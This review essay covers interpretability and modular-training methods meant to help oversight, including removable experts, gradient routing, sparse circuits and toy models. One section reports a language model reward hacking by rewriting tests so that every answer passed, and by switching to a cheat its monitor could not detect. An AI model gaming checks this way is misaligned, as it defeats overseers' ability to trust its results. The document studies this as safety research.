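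Real backups make a model sturdier and an ablation harder to interpret, because another part can do the removed part's job. Suppose two heads can each supply the name of a capital city. Removing either one changes little, so a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. If an overseer deletes only one of them to remove the knowledge, the model can still name the capital. Testing pairs would reveal the backup, but a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs, and some functions may have three or more backups.

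This is the trade-off the claim predicts, but only for the loss of a component. None of these experiments compared how models with more and less self-repair handle unfamiliar inputs.

### Keeping only some of the experts

Developers can also train a model so that its parts are easy to remove. Experts can be hard to remove from a standard mixture-of-experts model, even though each token uses only a few of them. The tokens of one document normally go to many different experts, so a single subject can require nearly all of them.

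Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, changed the routing so that all the tokens in a training document choose their experts from the same pool. The router averages its scores over the document's tokens and fills the pool with the highest-scoring experts. Documents about similar things tend to get similar pools, so groups of experts come to specialize in subjects without subject labels. The pool size varies at random from document to document, because a model trained with one fixed size did well only with subsets of experts of about that size.

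Wang and colleagues also had to change the usual way of training the router to use all experts equally. Balancing expert use over a few documents at a time pushed each document's tokens toward different experts and made training unstable. Balancing it over many documents worked because different documents could use different experts.

The researchers trained EMO and a standard model on a trillion tokens each. Both models had 128 experts per layer and used eight for each token. To prepare a model for one subject, such as physics, the researchers ran a few example questions through it, kept the experts with the highest average router scores and deleted the rest. EMO lost about one percentage point of accuracy with a quarter of its experts and about three with an eighth. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points in the same tests.

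On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, the full EMO model scored 42.8% and its eighth-size version 39.9%. This three-point loss is about a sixth of the full model's margin over guessing, so it is larger than it sounds. The standard model's 15-point loss would remove most of its margin, so the difference between the two models is still large.

The full EMO model also performs slightly worse than the standard one on most of the benchmarks, though Wang and colleagues describe the two as matched. It scored 57.9 against 59.7 on a set of tasks that require written answers and 12.0 against 13.9 on school mathematics problems, but slightly higher on MMLU, at 42.8 against 42.4. Small subsets of EMO can also do poorly when the subject isn't known in advance. In versions trained on less data, they did worse on MMLU's miscellaneous questions than models of the same size trained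 from scratch. The researchers left this category out of their averages because it isn't a specific subject, but the result matters to anyone deploying a subset, since a model cut down for physics may be brittle when users ask about other things.

These experiments show that a subset of experts is *sufficient* for a subject. Oversight often depends instead on showing that deleting a subset removes one ability and leaves the others intact. Wang and colleagues suggest disabling the experts for gambling or adult content in children's products, but their tests of expert subsets measure what the remaining model can do, and the unwanted ability might survive in other parts of the model.

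### Choosing where a model stores what it learns

Gradient routing targets this second problem. During ordinary training, an error signal, the gradient, flows backwards through the network and determines how each weight should change. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply this signal by a number at chosen points in the network. The numbers depend on the training example, and a one lets the signal through while a zero blocks it. For example, text about viruses can be made to change the weights of only a few chosen neurons, while the network still uses all its neurons to process that text.

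To make knowledge removable, researchers added extra neurons to a network, routed the unwanted material to them during training, and deleted them afterwards. They first tried this on a small model trained on children's stories, treating the fifth of the stories that were about forests and trees as unwanted. When they had labelled only some of the unwanted stories, deleting the extra neurons reduced the model's ability to predict such stories more than leaving the labelled ones out of training did.

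The researchers attribute this to absorption. Once the extra neurons learn from the labelled stories, they also help to predict the unlabelled ones. This leaves less error for the other neurons to correct, so those neurons learn less about forests. In another model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one position in the running total between layers, but words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position.

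The method had considerable drawbacks. The story model got worse at the stories it was supposed to keep, in proportion to how much data the researchers routed. Results depended heavily on which data they routed and where. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, they routed 20 words related to virology and then deleted the target neurons. The model's prediction error rose by 1.69 on biology texts relevant to weapons but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion harmed general text prediction more than prediction of the targeted material. They repaired the model with 32 steps of further training on ordinary text. After they retrained it on two of the biology texts, its error on such texts was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text.

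In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced this damage by setting the removable part to zero during training on some of the data that the model should keep, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and assigned biology to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each block of layers. For a given level of general performance, deleting those heads and neurons removed more knowledge of biology than training without the biology articles, even when the articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science were left out too.

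The knowledge was also hard to restore. An attacker who retrained the model on biology needed 350 steps to match an ordinary model, the same number as when the developers had left all four subjects out of the training data. When a standard method was used to suppress the knowledge after training, restoring it took only 50 steps. To measure how much knowledge escaped into the rest of the network, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens it was trained on.

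The Wikipedia model needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. The method does not protect against a user supplying the missing information in a prompt. The researchers judged their models too small to test meaningfully for dangerous abilities.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several removable modules in one model, so that a developer could give virologists a version with the virology module and everyone else a version without it. Their models had up to five billion parameters. In the most detailed test, a model with 800 million parameters had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Its performance was close to that of five separate models, each trained only on the permitted data, and it took a fifth of their total training compute.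 The modules added at most 10% to the active parameters in the layers that contained them.

The modular model had a clearer advantage over models trained without the labelled material when the researchers labelled only half the data. They scored each model by the fraction of its training an ordinary model needs to match it on the forbidden subjects, so lower is better. The modular model scored 0.60 and the others scored 0.85. Its score was still far from zero, partly because general knowledge of language helps with any subject. Roland and colleagues also warn that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. They don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

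The method can remove unwanted behavior as well as knowledge. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. The model, Qwen3-8B, had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equaled a target value and return a program that tested the answer. It could cheat by rewriting the test so that every answer passed, or by deleting the check that it had used each number only once. An automatic monitor could detect only the first kind of cheating.

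When the researchers penalized the cheating that the monitor detected, the model stopped using the first trick and used the second in about 26% of attempts. A developer who trusted the monitor would have concluded that the model was honest. Ward and colleagues then left the reward unchanged and added two sets of neurons, one to keep and one to delete. Training on attempts that the monitor flagged changed only the set to be deleted, while training on all other attempts changed both. Before the deletion, the model cheated with the first trick in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it hardly cheated at all, and it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. The second trick never became common, probably because the model was already getting its reward from the first.

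Ward and colleagues also trained the model on separate coding problems with only the permanent neurons switched on. This rehearsal made no significant difference in the arithmetic task. But in six toy tasks with a much smaller model, leaving out the rehearsal reduced performance to almost nothing in two tasks and below the untrained level in another. At least in some cases, a network keeps working after losing a part because it was trained with that part switched off. Developers can add this kind of robustness to a specialized network, but only against the removal they planned for.

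Even with rehearsal, the method often left the model worse at its intended task than a simple penalty did. Unflagged attempts change both sets of neurons, so some useful skill can end up in the set that developers delete. In some settings, the model also cheated on every attempt during training and never practised the real task. Deleting the removable neurons can also fail to eliminate cheating if what they learn from detected tricks doesn't carry over to undetected ones.

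## Language models trained with almost all weights at zero

Experts and removable modules divide a network into large parts, but each part can still be hard to interpret. A more radical way to make a model readable is to remove most of its connections. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models at OpenAI in which nearly all of these connections have a weight of exactly zero. Spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections, so limiting connections favors keeping each concept in one place. Mixture-of-experts models don't have this constraint because hardly any of their weights are zero, even though most are unused on any given token.

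The researchers trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. They also allowed only one activation in four to be nonzero in most places in the network.

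### Finding the circuit for one task

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable is a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. They gave every neuron and channel (a single number that a layer reads, writes or passes through an attention head) a switch that, when off, froze the unit at its average value over the training data. An optimizer set the switches to reduce the sum of the task error and a penalty for each unit left on. They aimed for an error of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

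Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit, the model did much worse on the task. The comparison was fair to the dense model in one respect, because Gao and colleagues measured neurons before a layer mixes their signals, which is where Arora and colleagues found that dense circuits are small.

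Counting connections favours the sparse model, though, just as counting parameters favoured Golechha and colleagues' clustered network. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) shows the problem in an image model whose weights were pruned after training. Its circuits had about three times fewer weights than the original's at 70% sparsity and about nine times fewer at 90%, but at equal fidelity they took up a slightly larger share of the network's units. Having fewer connections still helps someone tracing a circuit by hand, who has to follow every one, but the gain may not be sixteenfold.

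The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, which took about a day each. The one that closes strings has 12 units and nine connections. An early layer produces two signals at an opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" at each earlier position and copies a "value" from the positions that match best. In this circuit, a later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so at the end of the string it finds the opening mark and copies its type.

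The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could understand the circuit without knowing the task in advance. Only some of the circuit's units had the same meaning throughout the training data.

### A bracket counter that loses count

Another circuit determines, in three steps, whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. A flat list needs one, and a nested list (a list inside a list) needs two.

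1. Each opening bracket activates a few channels that act as bracket detectors.
2. An attention head with nearly identical keys at every position attends to all the text so far about equally. It therefore averages the detector signal and writes the result to a channel that represents nesting depth.
3. A head in a later layer compares this depth with a threshold. Above the threshold, it makes the model predict two closing brackets.

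The model can make mistakes because it averages over all the tokens. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1 and the threshold is 0.15. In a text of ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the threshold separates a flat list from a nested one. But two brackets in 40 tokens average only 0.05, and the model will treat the nested list as flat. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list can cause the opposite error. If the text has 12 tokens, its two opening brackets average 0.17, which is over the threshold, and the model will treat the flat list as nested.

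Gao and colleagues correctly predicted two failures from the circuit. A comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list twice. When they made nested lists longer, the full, unpruned model began to close them only once, and the errors tracked the strength of the depth channel. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so reading the circuit exposed a weakness that sparsity didn't create.

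This is also a good example of predicting behaviour on untested inputs, which overseers need to do and few interpretability studies attempt. But one failure on one task can't establish that sparse and dense models fail equally often. The researchers also knew which task they were investigating. The circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. They think the circuit would be hard to trace without data from the task, and an overseer looking for weaknesses that nobody has thought of yet wouldn't have that data.

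### The cost of the zeros

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on dense matrices and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues think that better software could narrow the gap, but that sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones. They also had trouble scaling models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, still lists unstable training and poor scalability as the method's main limitations.

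Among models of the same total size, those with more zero weights had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and made better predictions, so developers with enough computing power can make a model more readable without making it less capable.

In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers wrote that they accept the downside of having to train a special model because the resulting circuits are so clean. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI suggests getting around the inefficiency of this training by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models or by finding more efficient ways to train models for interpretability.

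Gao and colleagues made a start on extraction by training a sparse model with "bridges" that translate between its activity and a dense model's at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to the representation of whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest training bridged models on narrow subjects that matter for safety, such as deception.

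In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a dense weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, which avoids training a second model. They treat each link between the two matrices as a unit that they can switch off. At equal fidelity to the original model, the resulting circuits had fewer connections than those from rival methods, and the method used less than 1% of the data the others needed. It worked on a model with 27 billion parameters, but only for one matrix at a time. The largest model in which they replaced every attention and feed-forward matrix was GPT-2 small.

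Limiting active neurons instead of connections may produce a readable model with less training compute. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) lets only eight of 8,192 neurons in each layer be active at once. In a labelling test like the one Herbst and colleagues used on experts, descriptions of single neurons gave the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same prediction error, 67% for a dense model of the same width, and 50% for guessing. The models had five layers and were trained on children's stories, so it's unclear how far the result extends.

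### Whether the circuits are faithful

A small circuit helps an overseer only if the model uses it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the other units at their average values is an imperfect test of whether it does. A stricter test, called causal scrubbing, gives each supposedly irrelevant unit a value it took on some other text. In early experiments, they found this test much harder to pass.

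Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Drori measured circuit size in units, which avoids the advantage sparse models get when connections are counted. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, by a smaller margin.

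Drori then tested whether pruning can produce circuits that the model doesn't use. In the ordinary version of one task, the right continuation of "when mia was at the park," was "she". In a nonsense version, it was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit that followed it more than 95% of the time, using about 30 units compared with about ten for the real task. It's somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task takes more units, but 30 is still very few, and a circuit's low error on a task is clearly not enough to prove that the model contains a mechanism for it.

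Some units also worked differently after pruning. In one circuit, an attention head attended equally to every word, while in the full model the same head focused on the name. In another, a unit that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names in the circuit. A third circuit relied on a unit that detected questions, but in the full model that unit didn't distinguish questions from statements.

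The most worrying test for an overseer involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned the model using sentences with one male and one female name, where the pronoun can be predicted either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. These two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it must mostly have been using the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target error. Many of those found only the second rule, and their circuits got almost all the same-gender sentences wrong. Someone who read one of these circuits would have been confident but wrong about how the full model handles same-gender sentences.

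Part of the problem is the rescaling step that also accounted for some of the self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. Pruning triggers this rescaling, which lets a few units do what previously took many. When Drori held the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. The circuits also did better on same-gender sentences in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so fixing the rescaling isn't a full solution.

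Drori made one important change to the original procedure, setting switched-off units to zero rather than to their averages because zeros gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though a circuit just for matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed about 100 units. In the comments, one researcher reported generally getting smaller circuits with averages, but called the evidence of units changing roles "very crisp". Another had seen similar trouble with a different method, since with enough units to choose from, one can nearly always find some whose removal has effects that cancel out. This commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which units outside the circuit to switch off, because a faithful circuit should keep working whatever the adversary picks.

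Drori criticizes the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The bracket-counting result is less vulnerable to this criticism than most, because Gao and colleagues confirmed the effect of long lists on the full model. The 16-fold figure is more vulnerable, and Drori suggests checking whether it holds with a pruning method that passes a better test of faithfulness.

### Explaining one weight at a time

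Studying single weights avoids pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function describing those places. One function picks out the words "import" and "from".

To test a description, they switched the weight off everywhere except where the description applied:

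*R* = 1 − (*L*_d − *L*₀) / (*L*_off − *L*₀)

Here *L*₀ is the model's normal error, *L*_off is its error with the weight off everywhere, and *L*_d is its error with the weight on only in the described places. If removing the weight adds 10 units of error and restoring it in those places leaves 2 of them, *R* is 0.8. They also restored the weight only where the description did not apply. A description passed if restoring the weight where it applied recovered at least 75% of the effect, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the description applied to no more than half of the text.

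| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Drori's two models give the best comparison because both were trained on the same stories. On new text, the sparse model's rate fell by about half and the dense model's by almost nine-tenths, so most of the apparent readability of the dense weights was an artifact of the original sample.

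The method can also reveal detail that a label for a whole neuron misses. One neuron in the sparse code model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights have separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. But 85% of that model's nonzero weights lack a reliable description, and the descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. The rates of reliable description also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. The test also suits sparse models better, because single weights in the dense models rarely had much effect. A dense model may be easier to read in larger units, such as the neurons that Arora and colleagues used.

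Dense weights can also be misleading. Superposition can leave a model with strong connections that serve no purpose, called interference weights. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic describe one in a single-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. After the token "IN", as in ACETYLCHOLINE, the model's strongest direct connection raises the probability of "utions" as the next token. That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse, though other connections usually outweigh it. Someone reading the weights would mistake this connection for something the model had learned.

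Deleting such connections did not leave Turner and colleagues with a sparse, readable model. They wrote out all the direct connections between the model's tokens, features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. Removing the least influential 70% raised the error by only 0.01, compared with an error of about 3.3 at the end of training. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 but still left about 50 million connections, 17 times the original number of parameters. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference isn't enough and that the model needs to be described in better units. Sparse training prevents the problem by allowing few connections from the start, which is one benefit of its extra computation.

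### Sparse and dense models on unfamiliar inputs

A search found no systematic comparison of weight-sparse and dense language models under distribution shift, only indirect evidence. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse code model's error rises from 2.34 on Python to 3.70 on English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia, but they give no figures for a dense model on the same texts. Any model trained only on code would do worse on French, so the rise alone isn't evidence that sparsity makes a model brittle. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models do poorly on largely the same tokens, with about as much overlap as between two dense models trained from different random starts. This suggests that the two kinds of model learn similar things, but it doesn't show how they compare on unfamiliar text.

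*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that activity inside dense models becomes sparser, meaning fewer units are active, as inputs become less familiar. It speculates that training for this kind of sparsity could make models more robust. The paper is less relevant here than its title suggests, because nearly all the weights in these models are nonzero.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* found that pruned image models kept less accuracy than the original when random units were frozen at their average values. This fits the idea that a network with fewer connections has less redundancy, though these models were pruned after training rather than trained to be sparse.

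A proper comparison would also need to look beyond average error. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the smallest weights and tested the model on a task in which it has to pick the right one of two names. All 26 attention heads in the known circuit for the task remained, but the model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time. Yet by a standard measure, its general prediction error was lower than that of a model that had lost random attention heads. Two models with equal average error could likewise differ greatly on a particular task. OpenAI has released the weights of its sparse models, so the 20 Python tasks could be rerun on both sparse and dense models with longer files, odd formatting and misleading comments.

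## What simple mathematical models predict

Until someone runs such tests, small mathematical models can at least show why specialization might help or hurt when inputs change. They leave out most of what happens in a real network, but readers can check every step. One of the two models below compares specialists with a generalist, and the other deals with overlapping features.

### Specialists against a generalist

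*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) examines why mixture-of-experts models can outperform dense models with the same total number of parameters. It uses linear regression, which predicts a number by adding up weighted inputs. In the paper's version, the inputs fall into blocks, and each example belongs to one block. The right answer is a weighted sum of that block's inputs, and all other inputs have a true value of zero. But the predictor receives every input with random noise added, including the ones that should be zero.

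A generalist uses one set of weights for all the inputs at once. A specialist has weights for one block only and ignores the rest, and a router picks the specialist for each example. The two systems have the same number of weights in total. Sun and colleagues give each system the best weights it could learn from unlimited data and assume that the router is always right. The average squared errors are then

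Specialists: Σᵢ *p*ᵢ σ² βᵢᵀ *C*ᵢ (*C*ᵢ + σ²*I*)⁻¹ βᵢ

Generalist: Σᵢ *p*ᵢ σ² βᵢᵀ *C*ᵢ (*p*ᵢ*C*ᵢ + σ²*I*)⁻¹ βᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of examples that belong to block *i*, σ² is the variance of the noise, βᵢ is the vector of the block's true weights, *C*ᵢ is the covariance matrix of the block's inputs (how much they vary, separately and together), and *I* is the identity matrix. The formulas differ only in the *p*ᵢ inside the brackets. Since *p*ᵢ is at most 1, the generalist's error is at least as large as the specialists'.

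The formulas are theirs, but the following worked example is not. It has two equally common blocks with one input each. The signal has variance 1, the true weight is 1, and the noise has variance 0.25. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.

A specialist should multiply its input by 0.8, because 80% (1/1.25) of its input's variance is signal. This shrinks the signal by a fifth, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the error. The remaining noise adds 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.16, for a total error of 0.20.

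The generalist must weight each input the same whether or not the example belongs to that input's block. Each input is pure noise half the time, so its signal variance averages 0.5, and the best weight is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. With this weight, the answer is a third too small, which adds 0.11 to the squared error, and noise from both inputs adds another 0.22, for a total of 0.33.

The specialists' advantage comes from ignoring inputs that contain only noise. With perfect routing, they keep this advantage if the noise gets stronger after training. Each extra unit of noise variance adds 0.64 to the specialists' error and 0.89 to the generalist's, whereas the brittleness claim implies that the specialists' error should grow faster.

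According to Sun and colleagues, specialists should do better when noise increases if the signal in each block is more than four times as strong as the training noise. In the example, it is exactly four times as strong. Some such condition is necessary, because if the training noise had been as strong as the signal, the generalist would have given its inputs so little weight that it would do better than the specialists once the noise variance passed 7.

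They also prove that, under further assumptions, specialists generally learn faster by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step. Large differences in signal strength slow this method down, and a specialist is affected only by the differences within its own block. Faster learning doesn't help a network whose weights stay fixed, and the same limit applies to the AI Safety Camp's argument about relearning.

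### When the router makes mistakes

If the router sends an example from block 1 to the specialist for block 2, that specialist's input contains only noise. Missing the signal completely adds 1 to the error, and the noise adds 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.16. The total error is 1.16, which is worse than the error of 1 from answering zero.

If the router randomly sends examples to the wrong specialist with probability *q*, the average error is 0.20 + 0.96*q*. The specialists lose their advantage over the generalist, whose error is 0.33, when *q* reaches about 0.14.

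The break-even rate depends heavily on the number of blocks and the amount of noise. With ten equally common blocks it rises to 54%, because the generalist takes in noise from ten inputs. With two blocks and a noise variance of only 0.01, it falls to about 1%, because both systems are nearly perfect when routing is correct but a routing mistake still produces an error of about 1. So specialists can be most vulnerable to bad routing when inputs are clean.

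Real routers don't make mistakes at random. In the original two-block example, the best router chooses the block whose input is larger in absolute value. It is wrong about 27% of the time, almost twice the break-even rate, yet the specialists' error is about 0.31, still slightly below the generalist's. The mistakes happen mostly when the signal is weak, so the average error on misrouted examples is about 0.59 instead of 1.16. An overseer therefore can't judge how much misrouting matters from its frequency alone.

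The picture changes when the noise gets stronger after training. In the table, all weights stay as they were.

| Noise variance in use | Specialists, perfect router | Specialists, best possible router | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (as in training) | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.15 | 1.00 |

The specialists' lead grows with a perfect router, but with the best router possible in this example, they fall behind once the noise variance passes about 0.36. This is a clear case of the brittleness the claim predicts, and the router causes all of it.

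The result also depends on how easy the blocks are to tell apart. If each block had ten inputs instead of one, the router could compare the two groups as a whole. It would misroute only about 1% of examples at the original noise level and 14% at the highest, and the specialists would still perform better in every row.

Sun and colleagues also consider an example from one block that comes with a strong false signal on another block's input. Suppose the false signal has twice the usual amplitude. If the router still picks the right specialist, the false signal has no effect, and the error stays at 0.20. The generalist lets part of it in and has an error of 2.11. If the false signal misleads the router, the wrong specialist responds to it almost fully, and the error is 3.72. (These figures follow from the set-up. The simplified formulas printed in the theorem give different values and seem to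 contain a slip, because they make the generalist's squared error negative in this example when the false signal is only slightly stronger than usual.)

Sun and colleagues remark that this case involves a trade-off. Specialized experts do very well when the routing is correct, but they can do harm when it fails badly. A dense model may then perform better, for instance when only two experts are ever in use.

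### Why a near-perfect router is a strong assumption

Sun and colleagues defend their assumption of perfect routing with another theorem. They first identify the blocks by clustering the neurons of a trained dense model, which labels every example with the expert it needs. Learning to route is then an ordinary classification problem. They prove that with enough labelled examples, a standard classifier gets arbitrarily close to the best possible router, and they call the result nearly perfect. But in the two-block example, even the best possible router is wrong 27% of the time, however much data it has. They do say that the assumption is reasonable only when the signal is much stronger than the noise.

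Performance also depends on the shape of the boundaries a router can draw between experts. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats routing as dividing up the space of possible inputs, which works well only if the divisions match the regions where each expert is good. A router with linear scores can draw only straight boundaries, while quadratic scores allow curved ones. In the two-block example, the right boundary is a pair of crossing diagonals. The best single straight line misroutes about 41% of examples, which gives the specialists an error of about 0.53, well above the generalist's. In a real model, earlier layers can rearrange the input so that straight boundaries work better.

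He and colleagues also distinguish the error due to imperfect experts from the error due to learning the router. Sun and colleagues' formulas leave out the second. He and colleagues show how shared experts, which run on every input, can learn what all inputs have in common, so the routed experts need to learn only the rest. If so, misrouting should do less damage in a model with shared experts, because choosing the wrong routed expert affects only part of the answer.

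The generalist in this model is also weaker than a real dense network. It must be linear, so it can't ignore one input when the other is larger. The best possible predictor for the two-block example weights each specialist's answer by the probability that it is the right one, and its error is about 0.27. A large enough ordinary network could learn to do that without any experts. Sun and colleagues tested small nonlinear networks, but they supplied the correct routing.

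The model's account of oversight assumes that the specialists are distinct and that each one's role is known. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) examines when an accurate mixture-of-experts model also estimates its individual experts accurately. Experts with similar outputs can be hard to distinguish even when the estimate of their combined output is accurate. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that anyone has correctly identified what each expert does.

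### Five features in two dimensions

Routing keeps different jobs apart by running different parts of the network. Inside a single layer, features can interfere with each other because they share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues studied this with a toy model that, like those of Chaudhari and colleagues, compresses mostly absent features into a few dimensions and then reconstructs them. A feature that is present takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model works in two steps:

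*h* = *Wx* and *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

The matrix *W* gives each feature a direction in the layer, and *h* is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To recover a feature's value, the model computes how far *h* points in that feature's direction, adds a constant *b*, and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU.

Without the ReLU step and with simplified data, the training error behaves like

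*L* ≈ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ (*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ)²

where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i* and *W*ᵢ is its direction. The left-hand sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the right-hand sum is the cost of interference between features that aren't at right angles. In this linear version, storing more features than there are dimensions never pays. ReLU changes that. When only one feature is present, it can make other readings negative at no cost, because ReLU sets them to zero. A negative *b* removes small positive errors as well.

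Elhage and colleagues trained the model to store five features in two dimensions. When features were almost always present, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs, like the two-neuron code for cat, dog, horse and cow. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

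The overlaps in a pentagon are easy to calculate. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is about 0.31. Directions that aren't neighbours are 144° apart, with a cosine of about −0.81. Numbering the features around the pentagon, and leaving out ReLU and *b* for now, the reading for feature 1 is

*x*₁ + 0.31(*x*₂ + *x*₅) − 0.81(*x*₃ + *x*₄)

If someone changes each of the other four features by an amount *d* and leaves feature 1 alone, the reading shifts most when both neighbours rise and the other two fall. That shift is (2 × 0.31 + 2 × 0.81)*d*, or about 2.24*d*. (This calculation is not in Elhage and colleagues' paper.) If the four changes are random and independent, with standard deviation *d*, they partly cancel, and the typical shift is √(2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) × *d*, or about 1.22*d*. If the features didn't overlap, the shift would be zero in both cases, but only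 two features would fit.

No other arrangement of the five features would do better on average against random changes than the pentagon. According to Shi and colleagues, the squared overlaps of *n* directions of equal length in *m* dimensions add up to at least *n*(*n* − *m*)/*m*. For five features in two dimensions this limit is 7.5, or 1.5 per feature, and the pentagon meets it exactly (1.22 is the square root of 1.5). A different linear readout can reduce the total error, but the best one for the pentagon only multiplies every reading by 0.4, so interference stays as strong relative to the signal.

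In general, the typical shift from random changes is at least *d*√(*n*/*m* − 1). For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, that is 3*d*. But an attacker who picks the direction of every change could shift the reading by up to about 95*d*, because the effects of hundreds of small overlaps, which usually cancel, would all add up. So overlap should hurt adversarial robustness much more than robustness to random noise, and the gap should widen as layers grow.

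In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension. These attacks were limited to a tenth of the average size of the input. Training on adversarial attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks 80% as large as the input.

The protection comes from the lack of overlap, so the distributed animal code has it too, even though none of its neurons is specialized.

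### New combinations and missing features

Overlap can also cause failures without an attacker. If features 2 and 5 of the pentagon are both fully present, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 1. The layer's activity is then the same as if feature 1 alone were weakly present, so no readout can distinguish the two cases. With a *b* of −0.31, enough to filter out a single neighbour, the model's output would contain some of feature 1 and none of features 2 and 5, the two actually present.

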